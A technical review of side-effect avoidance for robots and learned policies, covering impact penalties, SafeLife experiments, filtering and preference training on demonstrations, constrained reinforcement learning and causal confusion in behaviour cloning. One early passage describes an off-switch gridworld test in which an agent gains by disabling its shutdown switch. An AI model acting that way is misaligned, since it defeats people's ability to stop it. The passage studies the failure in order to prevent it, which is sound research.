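| Agent | Don't wedge a crate in a corner | Don't bump into a person | Don't disable the off-switch | Don't put a rescued vase back | Don't block a moving pallet |
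|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, all changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

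The off-switch example shows why attainable utility penalises gains as well as losses. The agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and once it is off, it can pursue no goal. Disabling the switch therefore increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing. A penalty on decreases alone does not cover that increase, while a penalty on all changes discourages it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising all changes also discourages more of the changes people would welcome.

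Most of the advantage over relative reachability in this table seems to come from the baseline and the treatment of gains, not from using goals instead of states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and treated gains the same way. In the comparison by Krakovna and colleagues, both measures, once given a stepwise baseline, avoided interfering with the sushi belt, offsetting in the vase task and pushing the crate into the corner.

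The future-tasks bonus did equally well when the agent could compute it exactly. The agent took the sushi off the belt in every run without a baseline and in none with one. But exact computation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. Krakovna and colleagues then used a neural network to estimate how far away each future goal was. That agent caused an average of 0.12 side effects per run in the vase world, where an agent with no bonus always caused one, and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle, where the agent with no bonus caused three. It also interfered with the sushi in about one run in 20. Using the estimates, the agent avoided most of the damage, but a household robot that broke a vase on every eighth trip would not be acceptable.

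### SafeLife

The largest of these experiments took place in SafeLife, a video game built on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave agents tasks such as building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The reward ignored green cells. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have looked without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern added about 4 to the score.

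SafeLife has billions of states, too many for a table of values. The agent therefore spent its first 100,000 steps moving at random and recording what it saw. A neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of that reward it could obtain from each situation. It then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

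The comparison below is with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The figures come from randomly generated sets of eight levels.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

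It is surprising that a single arbitrary auxiliary reward protected green cells at all. Turner and colleagues suspect that how much an agent can achieve in a given state is strongly correlated across goals, so destroying a pattern reduces what the agent can achieve for almost any goal. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked poorly, and the researchers could not explain why. Their hypothesis alone would suggest that adding rewards should help, or at least do no harm.

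A cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting state, reduced side effects more than attainable utility did in two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, but the agent always earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing and moved erratically. This is the starting-state problem again, because the penalty included changes the agent could not prevent.

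The results have some limits. The researchers scored the agents on the levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew, although even the worst settings of the method did better than the unpenalised agent. The agent's behaviour was also sensitive to the penalty's weight. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

For imitation, the more important limit is that people wrote the task reward by hand in all the gridworld tests above and in SafeLife. That reward described the task correctly but left out the side effect. The experiments show that a penalty can make up for this omission. They don't show how a penalty performs alongside a reward inferred from demonstrations, which may also describe the task incorrectly.

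### Effects that people want

An agent that avoids all irreversible change would be useless in a kitchen, because making an omelette requires breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues reply that a penalty discourages such changes without forbidding them. If an omelette is worth 50 points and the penalty for breaking the eggs is 5, the agent breaks them. With the same penalty for breaking a vase, the agent walks around it when going straight through would gain only 2 points.

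In the coin puzzles, collected coins disappear, so the task requires irreversible acts. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state lost that reward when it collected its first coin, and then pushed boxes against walls to save time. The future-tasks agent collected the coins and went round the boxes, because its bonus still depended on being able to do other tasks it might be given later.

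A single penalty weight can fail when a wanted change is large but earns little reward. Suppose throwing out some old newspapers is worth 5 points to the user and counts as a change of size 8, while breaking a vase saves 3 points and counts as a change of size 4. The robot throws out the newspapers only if the penalty weight is below 0.625, and it spares the vase only if the weight is above 0.75, so no single weight gives the right behaviour in both cases.

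Designers can at least set the weight cautiously. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent completes its task. Krakovna and colleagues likewise used the highest weight at which the agent could still complete its task. This method sets the penalty's weight for a given task, but the newspaper example shows that the resulting penalty may still be too weak.

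Some wanted effects earn no task reward, such as putting a fresh battery in the toy train, which Shah and colleagues' penalised robots never did. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) attributes this failure to baselines that take no account of human preferences. Wiping up a spill and causing one are both changes, and a reachability measure scores one better than the other only if it affects what the agent can do next.

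These measures can also preserve the agent's options at the expense of other people's. A robot that locks a cupboard and keeps the key preserves its own options but reduces the household's. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues therefore argue that an agent must explicitly consider how its actions affect others. They tested a more general formulation in gridworlds.

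### Learning the penalty from people

If the trouble is that a general measure ignores preferences, people can tell the robot which effects they dislike. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room quickly. Its model of the task is sound but omits the fact that pushing the box over a rug makes the rug dirty. After deployment, the robot learns from people, who approve or reject its actions, correct them or demonstrate better ones. It can also explore by itself and observe the penalties. It then trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it has not asked about, and plans again.

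In this design, the robot puts the task first and minimises side effects within a fixed allowance, called slack, instead of adding the penalty to the task reward. If the fastest route takes 20 steps and the slack is 10, the robot picks the cleanest route of at most 30 steps. It will not take 200 steps to spare the rug, because a user might prefer a little dirt. Slack removes the need to express minutes and rug stains in the same unit, and it guarantees a limit on how much performance the user can lose. The same limit makes the method unsuitable for serious hazards, because the robot will take an unsafe route if every safe one takes more than 30 steps.

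Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) found in experiments that the method in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* reduced side effects, but that different kinds of feedback introduced different biases into what the robot learned.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose what kind of feedback to request. The robot groups similar situations, asks more questions in the groups where its predictions have been most wrong, and weighs what it might learn against the person's effort. A classifier then labels each action as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10, and the robot adds the predicted penalty to its task objective.

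In one of the formats, a person demonstrates a safe action in a given situation, and the robot compares it with the action it was about to take. If the two differ, the robot labels its own action as unacceptable, with the full penalty of 10. This gets information about harm directly from a demonstration, but it assumes that every difference is harmful. If the person passes the vase on the left and the robot would have passed safely on the right, the robot learns that passing on the right is as bad as smashing the vase.

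In simulation, demonstrations alone prevented fewer side effects than corrections did, but they were much more useful when combined with corrections. The best order for the two depended on the task. When the robot chose the feedback format itself, it avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives in four simulated domains. Avoiding side effects also made tasks take longer. In the vase world, the average cost of completing the task rose from 36 to 63, compared with 54 for an agent that knew the true penalties. The people giving feedback were mostly simulated, and their answers were always accurate. The robot also had features for vases and carpets from the start, so with this approach someone still has to decide what the robot can notice.

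### Adding a penalty to what demonstrations teach

The simplest way to join the two kinds of information is to infer a reward from demonstrations and subtract an impact penalty from it:

R̂(s, a) − λ · d(s, a)

Inverse reinforcement learning leaves the weight on the vase in the corner near zero, so the learned reward barely discourages the robot from breaking it. A separate side-effect penalty still covers the vase, because breaking it reduces what the robot can do later.

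The penalty gives less protection against errors in the learned reward. Suppose the robot has mistakenly learned that each step on carpet is worth 3 points, and a route through the vase includes four extra carpet steps. The error adds 12 points to that route. With relative reachability of 0.47 and a weight of 10, the penalty is 4.7, so the robot breaks the vase. A higher weight would prevent this, but a large enough error would still outweigh the penalty.

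Krakovna and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a penalty could instead serve as a prior for a learned reward. The arithmetic of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning shows why that might work. With a bell-shaped prior centred on w₀, with variance σ², each weight w changes in proportion to

(observed count − predicted count) − (w − w₀)/σ²

For the vase in the corner, both counts are close to zero, so the weight settles near w₀. If w₀ is zero, the robot receives almost no penalty for breaking the vase. If w₀ is −10 for anything irreversible, the penalty remains until demonstrations shift the weight. Demonstrations of omelette-making would do this for eggs, because they include far more broken eggs than the prior predicts. The penalty would then be a default that demonstrations can override. Demonstrators who carelessly break vases would override it for vases in the same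 way.

A cloned policy has no reward from which to subtract anything, but engineers can add a penalty when they fine-tune it. With a KL penalty of weight β to keep the new policy near the clone π₀, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp((R(a) − λ · d(a))/β)

where R is a task reward, if there is one. In the earlier example, fine-tuning on a reward that favoured the shortcut by 2 points, with β at 0.2, produced a policy that broke the vase in 69 per cent of runs. Adding a penalty of 4.7 turns the advantage of 2 into a disadvantage of 2.7, and the rate falls below one in a billion.

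By the same formula, fine-tuning can correct harm that the clone copied. If a clone of careless demonstrators breaks the vase in half its runs, fine-tuning with only the penalty and β at 1 would reduce the share to about 0.9 per cent. Heavily penalised agents also tend to freeze, but staying close to the clone should counteract this as long as the demonstrators seldom stood still.

These calculations take the measure of change as given, but obtaining one is the hard part on a real robot. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and attainable utility needs estimates of what the robot could achieve after each action. Both also need a sensible definition of doing nothing, which for an arm holding a full glass means to keep holding it. Simulators of household damage offer a more direct penalty, but only for the kinds of damage that someone has modelled.

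Part of this is easier with language-model agents, because other models can score their proposed actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation in this way. Several weaker models rate each proposed action and a cautious baseline action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between its ratings and the baseline's. The agent subtracts this penalty from each action's score and picks the action with the best result. The method only requires the weaker models to rate an action that departs from the baseline differently from the baseline itself, so they don't need to agree on what the agent should do.

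They also replace the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the harm observed at step t, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α and η both at 0.1, one violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so the weight holds steady when one step in ten does harm. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate stays at or below the target if the baseline action is always harmless and the raters can always tell other actions apart from it. In text-based adventure games, the method greatly reduced ethical violations while preserving much of the reward. It learns from violations after they happen, however, and Overman and Bayati say that it is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

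## The case for correcting the demonstrations

If someone steering a robot arm knocks over a wineglass while putting a box on a shelf, a policy cloned from that demonstration learns to do both. An impact penalty has to counteract the unwanted behavior after the policy has learned it. The alternative is to measure the harm in the recordings and change the training data.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of removing harmful recordings. If engineers clone only the recordings that pass a harm detector, the policy they are training towards is

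π(a | s, pass) ∝ π(a | s) · P(pass | s, a)

where π(a | s) describes the original demonstrators and P(pass | s, a) is the probability that a recording passes if it contains action a in state s. Suppose the demonstrators walk through the vase in half of 100 recordings. A detector that catches nine in ten of these leaves 5 harmful recordings and 50 harmless ones, so an accurate clone breaks the vase in about 9 per cent of runs.

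### Giving objects a health score

Most robot simulators don't model damage, so a dropped plate lands intact. *OopsieVerse* adds a damage model to two existing household simulators. The robot and every object start with a health of 100 and lose points at each time step through contact, heat and liquid. An object with several parts has the health of its most damaged part.

For contact, the software splits the forces on a part into F∥, which lies along the direction in which the part is accelerating, and F⊥, which doesn't. A collision or a drop makes F∥ large, while squeezing an object or pressing it against a surface makes F⊥ large. The health lost in one step is

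damage = Λ · max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0)

where E is the load the object tolerates, Λ sets how fast damage builds up beyond that, and α and β weight the two kinds of force. The settings for a vase are α = 1, β = 0.5, E = 30 and Λ = 10. A knock with an F∥ of 36 costs the vase 60 points, and a knock of 40 destroys it. A steady squeeze with an F⊥ of 40 does no damage, because half of 40 is below the tolerated load.

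Heat damage grows the further an object's temperature is outside its safe range. Liquid damage depends on how many simulated liquid particles touch the object. A laptop tolerates 20 particles and loses 5 points per step for each extra one, so 40 particles destroy it in one step. Only one of the two simulators tracks heat and liquid.

### Five ways of choosing the recordings

Human operators demonstrated five tasks in simulation: shelving a cereal box among bottles and glasses, pouring water near a laptop, adding a log to a fire, picking up an egg, and wiping a counter. In half of the recordings, they could see a live health bar for each object, which showed damage outside the camera's view, such as a bottle falling behind furniture. The paper gives the total as 90 demonstrations in one place and 450 in another, but its breakdown lists 60 or 90 for each task.

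The researchers then trained policies on five selections of this data:

- all recordings
- only those with live health feedback
- only those without it
- all recordings except those in which any object's health fell below 95
- all recordings, minus the individual time steps that led to more than 5 points of damage within the next eight steps

Each policy ran 30 times per task, and a completion counted as safe if every object's health stayed above 95. On the wiping task, the policy trained on all recordings always finished, but only 35 per cent of its runs were safe. The damage in this task is to the robot's own arm, from pressing too hard on the counter. Across the five tasks, the three selections that used health information produced substantially more safe completions, with little loss in overall completion. In the shelving task, the policy trained on filtered recordings more often put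 the box down next to a paper bag and away from the glasses.

The researchers also transferred policies for shelving and pouring to a real robot arm and ran each one ten times. The policies trained without health feedback behaved unsafely in 75 per cent of trials (15 of 20), and those trained on filtered recordings did so in 15 per cent (3 of 20). With filtering, completion rose only slightly, from 70 to 75 per cent, but safe completion rose from 5 to 65 per cent.

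Twenty trials is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The filtered set also included recordings made with health bars, so filtering may not account for all of the difference. The policies received the positions of objects directly, so the trials didn't test whether a robot can recognise a fragile object through a camera.

### Fine-tuning with a damage penalty

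The health scores can also replace the general measure of change in an impact penalty, so that the robot loses reward in proportion to the damage it does. The researchers trained a policy to move a cup of water by cloning 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. It always completed the task but did so safely in only 20 per cent of runs. Fine-tuning with the penalty raised the safe completion rate to 100 per cent. The gain was smaller for shelving, where the rate rose from 13 to 33 per cent. In the shelving experiment, fine-tuning did not change the cloned policy's weights and only steered the random noise from which the policy generates movements.

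A third policy learned, without any demonstrations, to put down a plate. Its task reward increased as the plate got closer to the target, so without the penalty the policy learned to drop the plate. With the penalty, safe completion rose from almost zero to more than 80 per cent.

The researchers also tested GR00T, Nvidia's vision-language-action model, without further training. It opened a microwave door in 92 per cent of runs but avoided all damage in only 4 per cent. It turned on a stove in 88 per cent of runs, 8 per cent of them safely, and lit a wood fire in 60 per cent, never safely. It moved an object from a counter into a microwave in only 20 per cent of runs, all of them safe. These figures depend on how fragile the researchers made each object and the robot.

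### What a filter discards and what it keeps

Removing whole recordings can waste a lot of data. If each step of a 200-step task has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage, only 13 per cent of recordings would be kept. Removing just the eight steps before each accident would keep about 92 per cent of the steps, but would miss causes that act more slowly. If the demonstrator leaves a bottle on the edge of a shelf and it falls 20 steps later, the careless placement stays in the data.

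Filtering also removes recordings mainly from the most dangerous scenes. Suppose demonstrators damage something in 5 of 100 recordings of an empty shelf and in 80 of 100 recordings of a crowded one. Filtering leaves 95 recordings of the empty shelf and 20 of the crowded one, so the policy has far fewer examples of the scene that requires more care.

A filter based on outcomes also keeps careless runs that happened to end well. Suppose half of the demonstrators swing the box past a wineglass and break it one time in five, while the others move slowly and break it one time in 100. After filtering, careless runs still make up 45 per cent of the data. A policy that copies both styles in that proportion breaks the glass in 9.5 per cent of runs, compared with 10.5 per cent without the filter. Live health bars may help more, because an operator who sees a glass lose health can take more care in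 later recordings.

### Training on pairs of successful runs

Unsafe runs can be useful if the policy learns that they are worse than safe ones. Fan and colleagues, whose benchmark also measures unsafe success in existing policies, tried this with π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The model made 1,600 attempts at ten tabletop tasks, eight from each starting position. It succeeded 1,577 times, but 202 of those successes broke a safety condition, almost always because the arm moved some other object by more than 5 millimetres. Matching safe and unsafe successes from the same starting position gave 607 pairs.

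The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the safe run of each pair more likely relative to the unsafe one. In the version for this kind of robot policy, it minimises

log(1 + exp(β[(L(e⁺) − L₀(e⁺)) − (L(e⁻) − L₀(e⁻))])) + λL(e⁺)

Here e⁺ is the safe run and e⁻ the unsafe one. L is the policy's average error in predicting the movements of a run, and L₀ is the same error for a frozen copy of the original policy. At first the two are equal, so the logarithm is 0.69. With β at 200, as in the experiment, the logarithm drops to 0.13 once the error has fallen by 0.005 on the safe run and risen by 0.005 on the unsafe one. The last term keeps the policy imitating the safe run, since the policy could otherwise lower the loss just by getting worse at predicting the unsafe one.

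Fan and colleagues compared this with several kinds of imitation, using 200 test runs for each policy. They measured safety as the percentage of all runs that broke no condition.

| Further training | Success (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 85.0 |
| Imitating random successes | 99.0 | 84.0 |
| Imitating random safe successes | 99.0 | 86.0 |
| Imitating the safe successes with the widest safety margins | 98.5 | 86.5 |
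| Imitating safe successes, with extra copies for the two worst tasks | 99.5 | 88.0 |
| Imitating all runs, with "good" or "bad" added to the instruction | 99.5 | 84.0 |
| Preference pairs, average of three training runs | 98.7 | 90.8 |

Ordinary filtering gained at most 1.5 percentage points, or three test runs, possibly because the safe and unsafe runs were nearly identical. An arm that nudges a bowl by 4 millimetres makes almost the same movements as one that nudges it by 6, so imitating the first run does little to discourage the second. Pairing a safe run with an unsafe one concentrates the training on the difference between them. Labelling the runs in the instruction did not help here. Language model developers have also tried changing the prompts attached to bad examples.

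The three preference-trained policies varied widely, with safety rates of 88.5, 89.5 and 94.5 per cent. The lowest is barely above the best result from imitation. The test used the same ten tasks and scoring program as training, but new starting positions. The results therefore show that the policies learned to push other objects less often, but not that they avoid side effects in general. The method also needs at least one safe success from a starting position to compare with the unsafe ones. From three starting positions in one task, the policy produced unsafe successes but no safe ones, so those positions yielded no pairs.

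### Learning from undesirable demonstrations

Sometimes engineers have clear examples of bad behaviour and few reliable examples of good behaviour. A company with driving records, for instance, may be able to pick out traffic violations without knowing which of the other trips were driven well. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, train a policy from a set of undesirable recordings and a larger unlabelled set that mixes good and bad. They look for a policy π and a reward r that minimise

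E_bad(r) − E_π(r) − H(π) + ψ(r)

where E_bad(r) is the average reward of the undesirable behaviour and E_π(r) that of the policy. H(π) measures how varied the policy's actions are, and ψ(r) stops the rewards from growing without limit. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator look good. UNIQ looks for one that makes the bad demonstrators look bad, and trains the policy to behave as differently from them as possible.

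A robot that throws the vase out of the window behaves differently from one that walks through it, but the vase still breaks, so behaving differently is not enough. UNIQ therefore trains its final policy on actions that somebody took. It clones the unlabelled recordings, giving exponentially more weight to actions with a higher long-run value under the learned reward.

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on simulated robots that earn points for reaching goals or pressing buttons and are penalised for violations such as collisions. In the results below, the unlabelled set contained 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe runs.

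| Task | Return, cloning everything | Return, UNIQ | Cost, cloning everything | Cost, UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 27.1 | 23.4 | 48.8 | 27.1 |
| Car, reach goals | 34.1 | 27.9 | 52.0 | 31.0 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 29.2 | 10.3 | 118.7 | 19.1 |
| Car, press buttons | 21.0 | 5.1 | 191.4 | 65.8 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost of the six methods in all of these tests, but it lost a lot of reward on the button tasks. For the car, cost fell by 66 per cent and return by 76 per cent, so the robot incurred more cost for each point it earned, and its improved safety came largely from doing less. Hoang and colleagues explain that few high-reward options remained once the policy avoided the undesirable actions. They also note that a bad recording may contain good actions. If a driver steers well for ten minutes and then runs a red light, labelling the whole trip undesirable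 also penalises the good steering.

Adding even a few good recordings makes the target clearer. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, minimise

KL(d ‖ d_good) − α · KL(d ‖ d_bad)

where each d is an occupancy measure: the policy's own, that of the good recordings and that of the bad ones. They proved that this objective is convex if α is at most 1, so that an optimiser can't get stuck in a false minimum. Over 18 simulated datasets, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert 100, the method averaged 94.1 with the bad recordings and 78.8 without them. "Bad" mostly meant clumsy in these tests, however, and the score measured skill at the task, so they do not show that the method prevents side effects.

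### Setting a limit on violations

A developer can also start from a cloned policy and let it make mistakes in a simulator, where they cost nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this with a policy that its developers had trained purely by imitation. The simulated homes contained tight corners, obstacles that move out of the robot's view, groups of fragile objects, things balanced on edges and dangerous equipment such as lit stoves. Training maximises the task reward J(π) while keeping the expected cost Cᵢ(π) of each kind of violation below a limit bᵢ. In its usual form, the problem is

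max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − Σ λᵢ(Cᵢ(π) − bᵢ)

Each λᵢ is a penalty weight that adjusts to the observed violations, much like the one in Overman and Bayati's method. The table compares the imitation policy with two versions trained further by reinforcement learning, one using FLaRe, an earlier method that rewards only task success, and the other using the constrained training. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of violations per run.

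| Task | Imitation only | Trained for success | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0% / 13.5 | 82.2% / 12.4 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86.0% / 10.3 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 14.0% / 14.0 | 60.5% / 43.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

The constrained training cut the total cost by 83.58 per cent and raised the success rate by 3.85 per cent compared with FLaRe. On the fetching task, training for success alone tripled the cloned policy's violations. The constrained policy also stayed relatively safe when Zhang and colleagues gave it impossible tasks, with an average cost of 2.2 per run compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

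The limit was one fifth of FLaRe's cost, so the method aims to reduce violations rather than eliminate them. The fetching robot still committed more than eight per run. A limit on the average also permits rare disasters, since one run with 100 violations and 99 runs with none average one violation per run. *ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses this by estimating the states from which the robot can still avoid harm (those outside the backward reachable tube). The policy pursues reward inside this region and concentrates on recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced cost by an average of 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA.

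### Who decides what counts as damage

Every method here depends on someone's definition of harm. In *OopsieVerse*, people set the fragility of each object by hand. A wine bottle tolerates a load of 50 and a beer bottle only 15, and changing these numbers changes which recordings the filter keeps. Fan and colleagues also had to choose a number when they tried to add a limit on contact loads to the safety score. Rescoring 600 recorded runs took 1.3 seconds of computing, but they could not find a defensible value and left the limit out.

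Vision-language models could take over some of this work. Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour, in *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, showed several models 100 images of objects about to hit a robot and asked them to rate the risk of damage from 0 to 10. The ratings were plausible but differed between models, so a filter that rejects everything above 5 would keep different recordings depending on the model. Preference pairs should be less sensitive to this, because they only require judging which of two runs is worse. *ShieldVLA* already uses such ratings instead of hand-written cost labels.

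Existing recordings often lack the information needed to judge them. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that its authors knew of no robot manipulation dataset from which they could reliably label individual moments as safe or unsafe. They generated 5,000 new runs in simulation, arranging obstacles so that 88.6 per cent of the runs contained at least one violation.

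New demonstrations can also replace those a filter removes. *MANIGUARD* (2026) provides 8,000 demonstrations, 40 for each of 200 tasks, all from runs that were both successful and safe. *LIBERO-Safety* provides about 19,700 collision-free demonstrations, but when its developers tested models, including some trained on these demonstrations, they still found what they call fundamental bottlenecks.

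A policy learns little from safe demonstrations about a hazard that never appears in them. Limiting violations during training also has little effect if the policy seldom has the chance to commit any. Zhang and colleagues repeated their training with the same constraints and algorithm, but in simple one-room scenes without the deliberately placed hazards. In the hazardous homes, the resulting policy had a safety cost of 5.01 per run, up from 1.85, and a success rate of 64.5 per cent, down from 86.5.

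Hazards that the scoring program cannot detect are harder to notice, because developers often use the same program to choose the training data and to test the resulting policy. *MANIGUARD* does this so that "safe" means the same thing in both steps. But in a simulator that doesn't track heat, a demonstrator could leave a plastic bowl on a lit stove and every object would keep its full health. The recording would pass the filter, and a policy that learned to do the same would pass the safety test.

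## Do cloned policies inherit the demonstrator's care?

People who favour keeping a policy close to the demonstrator expect the policy to inherit the demonstrator's care along with the task. The error bounds for cloning support this view as long as the policy copies almost perfectly and its surroundings stay the same. People who favour penalties or inferred rules expect some of the care to be lost. Driving research from 2018 to 2020, before vision-language-action models existed, showed how this happens.

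### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a careful driver. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but on the road only the second brakes for pedestrians, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. "Causal confusion" has become the usual name for this problem.

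A hypothetical recording shows why training doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose it has 1,000 steps, and the driver brakes ten times for 20 steps each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong at the first step of each braking period, when the light isn't on yet, and at the first step afterwards, when it is still on. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is right 98 per cent of the time. But ten of those errors occur just when a pedestrian steps out. A policy that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

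The light is a spurious feature. It predicts the next action because a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a moment later. That pattern breaks only when the policy drives, because its own actions then control the light. In causal notation, cloning learns p(A | X), which describes what the driver does when the light happens to be on, but a reliable policy needs p(A | do(X)), which describes what the driver would do if somebody switched the light on by hand. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard as the hidden common cause of both the braking and the light.

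De Haan and colleagues gave some policies an extra input that should have been harmless, the demonstrator's previous action. In three Atari games they printed it on the screen as a small symbol, and in two simpler control tasks they added it to the list of inputs. The policies with this input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions on held-out recordings but made the policy play worse.

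In a realistic simulated city, Wang and colleagues found that a driving policy given its car's recent positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without them. When driving, however, it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the policy without that history, and went only about half as far.

### Repair by intervention

De Haan and colleagues propose fixing this by testing which inputs matter. A state with n separate features has 2ⁿ possible subsets of features. They train a single network on randomly chosen subsets, hiding the rest, so that it contains a policy for each subset. They then look for the right subset in one of two ways. They either run some of these policies and use the total reward of each run to estimate how much each feature contributes to it, or ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

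Running the policies worked well. In the two control tasks, the method found the true causes and discarded the previous action within tens of runs. In Pong and one other Atari game, it fully removed the disadvantage caused by the extra symbol. Asking the demonstrator worked in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. The method needs each feature to represent one thing, and results got worse when the researchers mixed the features.

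The more successful version has a serious gap in handling side effects, because it picks the features that earn the most task reward. Suppose one policy swerves in response to the vase and another swerves at a particular spot on the floor. If the reward counts only reaching the door, both policies score the same, so the test doesn't favor the one responding to the vase. Asking the demonstrator could separate them, but only if someone moves the vase first. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses interventions on a run's starting state to find and hide confusing features, without queries or test runs. Moving the vase before the demonstrator sets off would be one such intervention.

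### Repeating the last action

A policy can make this mistake without a brake light if it can work out the previous action from recent camera images. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every step of the recording correctly except the one where the car starts moving, but on the road it would wait at the light forever.

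A separate network trained to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine was more accurate for the clone than for its demonstrator on all six simulated robots tested. The more predictable clones tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

Their remedy makes the policy forget part of the past. The policy first compresses what it sees into a summary e. A second network tries to guess the previous action from e and the correct next action, and the policy learns to make that guess fail by maximising

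H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

which measures how uncertain the previous action remains. Including aₜ matters because the two actions are usually similar, so removing everything about the previous action would also remove what the policy needs to choose the next one.

The full method raised the walking robot's reward from 592 to 1,296, about half of what the demonstrator earned. For a hopping robot, a version with only the second network more than doubled the reward, although its error in predicting the demonstrator's next action was ten times as large. On this task, a lower cloning loss went with worse behaviour. The method did not yet help much when policies worked from images.

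### Careful demonstrators, careless clones

These simulated robots show that clones lose skill. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing whether clones lose care, because the researchers programmed the demonstrator and knew how careful it was. It slowed down for pedestrians between 15 and 5 metres away and stopped for any that were closer. It also had the exact position of every car and person, while the cloned policies had only a camera image, their own speed and directions such as "turn left".

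A trip counted as successful if the car reached its destination in time without a significant collision. The table gives the success rates of the best clone.

| Traffic | Training town | New town and new weather |
|---|---|---|
| Empty streets | 97% | 90% |
| Regular traffic | 83% | 56% |
| Dense traffic | 42% | 24% |

Some of the failures were crashes, and in others the car stopped and never set off again. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the clones learned that low speed means no acceleration. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. More data made it worse, and most of the best results came from 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100. Training the clones to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but didn't remove it. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous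 Driving* (2023) still treats it as a common fault in cloned driving policies.

Two policies trained on the same data with the same settings, but with different random seeds, failed in different ways. One often drove into other cars, while the other tended to stop when there was nothing to stop for.

The inertia problem is good evidence that a policy can copy careful behaviour without learning what prompted it. The cause of the crashes is less clear. The demonstrator reacted to exact positions, which the clone had to estimate from one image, so some of the demonstrator's care may have depended on information the clone never received. Crashes in a new town could also be due to distribution shift.

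### Teaching a car about collisions

A demonstrator can also be so careful that the recordings contain almost no examples of danger. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at the driverless-car company Waymo, had about 60 days of continuous driving data with no real collisions. In *ChauffeurNet*, they concluded that a policy trained on such data would learn to avoid collisions only implicitly and would generalise poorly. Their cloned policy sometimes drove into a car parked on a narrow street, or got stuck behind it.

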